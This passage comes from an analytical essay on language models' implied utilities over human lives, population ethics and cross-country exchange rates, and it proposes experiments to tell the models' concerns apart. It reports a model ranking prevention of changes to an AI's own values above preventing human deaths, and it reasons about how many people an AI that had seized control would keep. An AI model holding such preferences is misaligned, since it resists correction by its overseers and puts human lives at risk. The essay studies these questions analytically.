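where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and both variances are 1, the model picks the better one about 76 percent of the time. Utilities of this kind predicted the choices of large models better than those of small ones. The largest models also went in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less than 1 percent of the time.

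To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people, N, as well as their country. For each country they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

and worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 10 American lives equalled one Japanese life.

The logarithm often fitted very well, but the fit that Mazeika and colleagues show is for amounts of wellbeing given to particular individuals, not for lives saved. They also left out exchange rates for cases where the logarithm fitted poorly, so the rates they report are weaker evidence for a logarithmic curve than they might seem.

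### What a logarithmic curve would imply

Taken literally, the curve means that every doubling of the number of lives adds the same value. So rescuing 1,000 people for certain would be exactly as good as a coin flip between rescuing 1 person and rescuing 1 million.

An AI that valued the size of the human population in this way would stop adding people at N = a/k, as in the earlier model of diminishing returns, and this number is finite whenever supporting people takes resources.

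The published exchange rates don't determine a. If the curves for Japan and the United States have the same a and differ only in b, a rate of ten to one means that b is higher for Japan by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. But one more person is worth a/N in either country, so an AI that treated the two populations separately would stop at the same number for both. The ten-to-one rate is compatible with a best population size of a hundred or a hundred billion.

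The formula also fails at N = 0, where the logarithm falls to minus infinity. An existence concern depends only on whether any people exist, so the curve can't be used to measure it.

The logarithm might not describe how much the models value lives. If the variances are equal, the curve implies that a model chooses 20 lives over 10 as reliably as 2,000 over 1,000. A model that valued every life equally could produce the same pattern if it compared numbers by their ratio and made mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this problem by also testing gambles. They found that larger models value a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results, which suggests the utilities measure more than how easily a model tells two outcomes apart. However, their example is a gamble over money, and a similar test with lives would be more informative here.

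### Rescues and births

An AI with only an existence concern should be indifferent between saving 10 people and saving 1,000, since billions of others are alive either way. An AI with only an average-welfare concern should be nearly indifferent too, unless the people saved are much better or worse off than average. Arctotherium (2025), in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, repeated the exchange-rate experiment on newer models and found that almost all of them preferred saving more lives to saving fewer. If these answers reflect real preferences, neither concern is the only one those models have, though they could hold one alongside others.

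A concern for living people and a concern for the number of people both favour rescuing more people. They differ over whether to create a person who would otherwise never exist, which the experiment doesn't test. A logarithmic curve, where each additional person saved adds less value, would be strange under a concern for living people, because the thousandth person has as much to lose as the first.

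### Answers that change with the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities depended on how they presented the questions. They translated the questions into other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long extracts from software projects. The utilities stayed highly correlated. But utilities can be highly correlated across many varied outcomes even if the exchange rate between two of those outcomes changes a lot.

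A commenter who reran the published code suspected that the models were choosing which news they would rather hear. News that someone was rescued also implies that they had been ill. When the commenter spelled out who would die under each option, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. The paper's first author replied that the questions deliberately compare whole states of the world, and that letting models reason before they answer brings the rates much closer to one. Questions about population could mislead in the same way, because news that there will be a trillion people also suggests that humanity has prospered.

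*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gave GPT-4o a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and the model chose "no preference" for every pair among 11 countries. Without the midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. The original design can also register indifference, since a model without a preference tends to pick the same letter when the options are swapped, which averages to 50 percent for each. So GPT-4o may have a slight preference that it drops when a neutral answer is available, or it may use the neutral answer to avoid an awkward question, and its answers alone don't show which.

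The task in which a choice is presented also affects how models value outcomes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same choices, presented either alone or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed across these five settings, but the ratios between their utilities did. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

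The effect on human numbers depends on the form of the concern. If the value the AI places on a population grows with the logarithm of its size, making people worth 2.47 times as much relative to the AI's other aims would raise the number it prefers to keep from, say, 6.9 million to 17 million. With a constant value per person and a fixed exchange rate, the same shift could take the AI from keeping nobody to keeping as many people as it can support.

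Newer models also differ from one another. Arctotherium found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked nationalities much as GPT-4o had, while Gemini 2.5 Flash valued Nigerians, its most favoured group, only 33 percent above the French, its least favoured. GPT-5 was almost perfectly even-handed, but it was asked about deaths rather than rescues. Arctotherium couldn't afford to let any of the models reason first, and reasoning might bring the rates closer to one. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers later models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it ranks people, companies and countries by how much the models trust or welcome them, and doesn't vary the number of lives.

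### From today's models to a future AI

A commenter on *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* accepts that a model's quick, unreflective values presumably play some role in more advanced systems built from language models, but thinks it matters more that today's models are nothing like the systems people will need to align. Soares and Yudkowsky also think an AI's preferences are likely to change as it becomes more capable.

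Training can change a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly and trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 10,000 of the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73 to 91 percent. If so little training can change a model's answers about hundreds of outcomes, its current answers are a poor guide to its preferences after much more training for other purposes.

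It is also unclear how closely the models' answers match what they would do. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility just over 60 percent of the time, but these choices were hypothetical, and the models presumably knew that.

### Tests of population ethics

Tests of whether language models accept the Repugnant Conclusion, or consider it good to add happy people, are hard to find. The closest tests cover other parts of ethics. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) reports that most models strongly reject harming some people to benefit others and strongly endorse impartial concern for everyone's good. Larger models are closer to ordinary people on impartial concern. Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench gives models 100 everyday dilemmas between duty and good results. According to The Decoder's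 *Same prompt, different morals*, Claude Opus 4.7 went along with only 24 percent of requests that would violate a duty.

A strong reluctance to harm people resembles the rule against killing, which would keep about 8 billion people alive and give the AI no reason to want births. But an AI that had seized control of the world would already have broken several such duties, so it's doubtful how much of the reluctance would remain.

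Caviola et al. (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, put the missing questions to people in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Participants preferred populations with more total welfare and also populations with higher average welfare. They considered a population good overall only if it had more happy than unhappy people. A model that learned its concern from human writing might pick up a similar mixture, in which case no single one of the four forms would describe that concern.

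### An experiment to tell the forms apart

A better experiment would separately vary the number of people, their welfare and how much the AI gives up for them. It would begin with choices that take nothing from the AI, and state that everything else stays the same. In the table, a "number concern" is a concern for how many people are alive at one time. The last three choices are about a distant year, after everyone now living has died.

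| Choice | Existence concern | Concern for living people | Number concern | Average-welfare concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 8 billion people as well off as those now alive, or add nobody | No preference | No preference | Add them | No preference |
| Keep the 8 billion people now alive, or replace them with 8 billion equally happy others | No preference | Keep them | No preference | No preference |
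| 8 billion people with a welfare of 5, or 8 billion with a welfare of 8 | No preference | No preference | No preference, or 8 if it values total welfare | Welfare of 8 |
| 10 billion people with a welfare of 8, or 20 billion with a welfare of 5 | No preference | No preference | 20 billion | 10 billion |
| 10,000 people, or nobody | 10,000 | No preference | 10,000 | Depends on how it treats an average over nobody |

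Each column has a different pattern, and "no preference" is often the informative answer, so the models would need that option. The researchers would also have to ask each question with the options in both orders to catch models that choose a letter at random.

In the second stage, the model would have a budget of something it values, such as computing power for another project, and would decide how much of it to give up to double the human population. Suppose it would give up 1 unit to go from 1 million people to 2 million. To go from 1 billion to 2 billion, it should give up 1,000 units if it values everyone equally, 1 unit if the value it places on population is logarithmic, and almost nothing if that value has a ceiling and q is one million. An AI with only an existence concern would give up nothing for either doubling if 1 million people were already enough to keep humanity going.

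Making the budget a thousand times larger would then help distinguish a fixed share from a fixed exchange rate. A model with a fixed share would spend a thousand times as much on people, while one with a fixed exchange rate, and a constant value for each unit spent on its other aims, would still refuse any price it had refused before. Gambles over population size would show whether a logarithmic curve reflects how the model values people or just its difficulty comparing large numbers.

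A model trained on the philosophical literature might repeat a textbook position. Researchers could therefore hide the same choices in practical tasks, such as planning a settlement on a fixed supply of energy, and compare the plans with the model's direct answers. They could let the model reason at length in some trials and answer immediately in others. Repeating these tests at several stages of training would show whether the model's answers settle in one column of the table as it becomes more capable or keep moving between columns.
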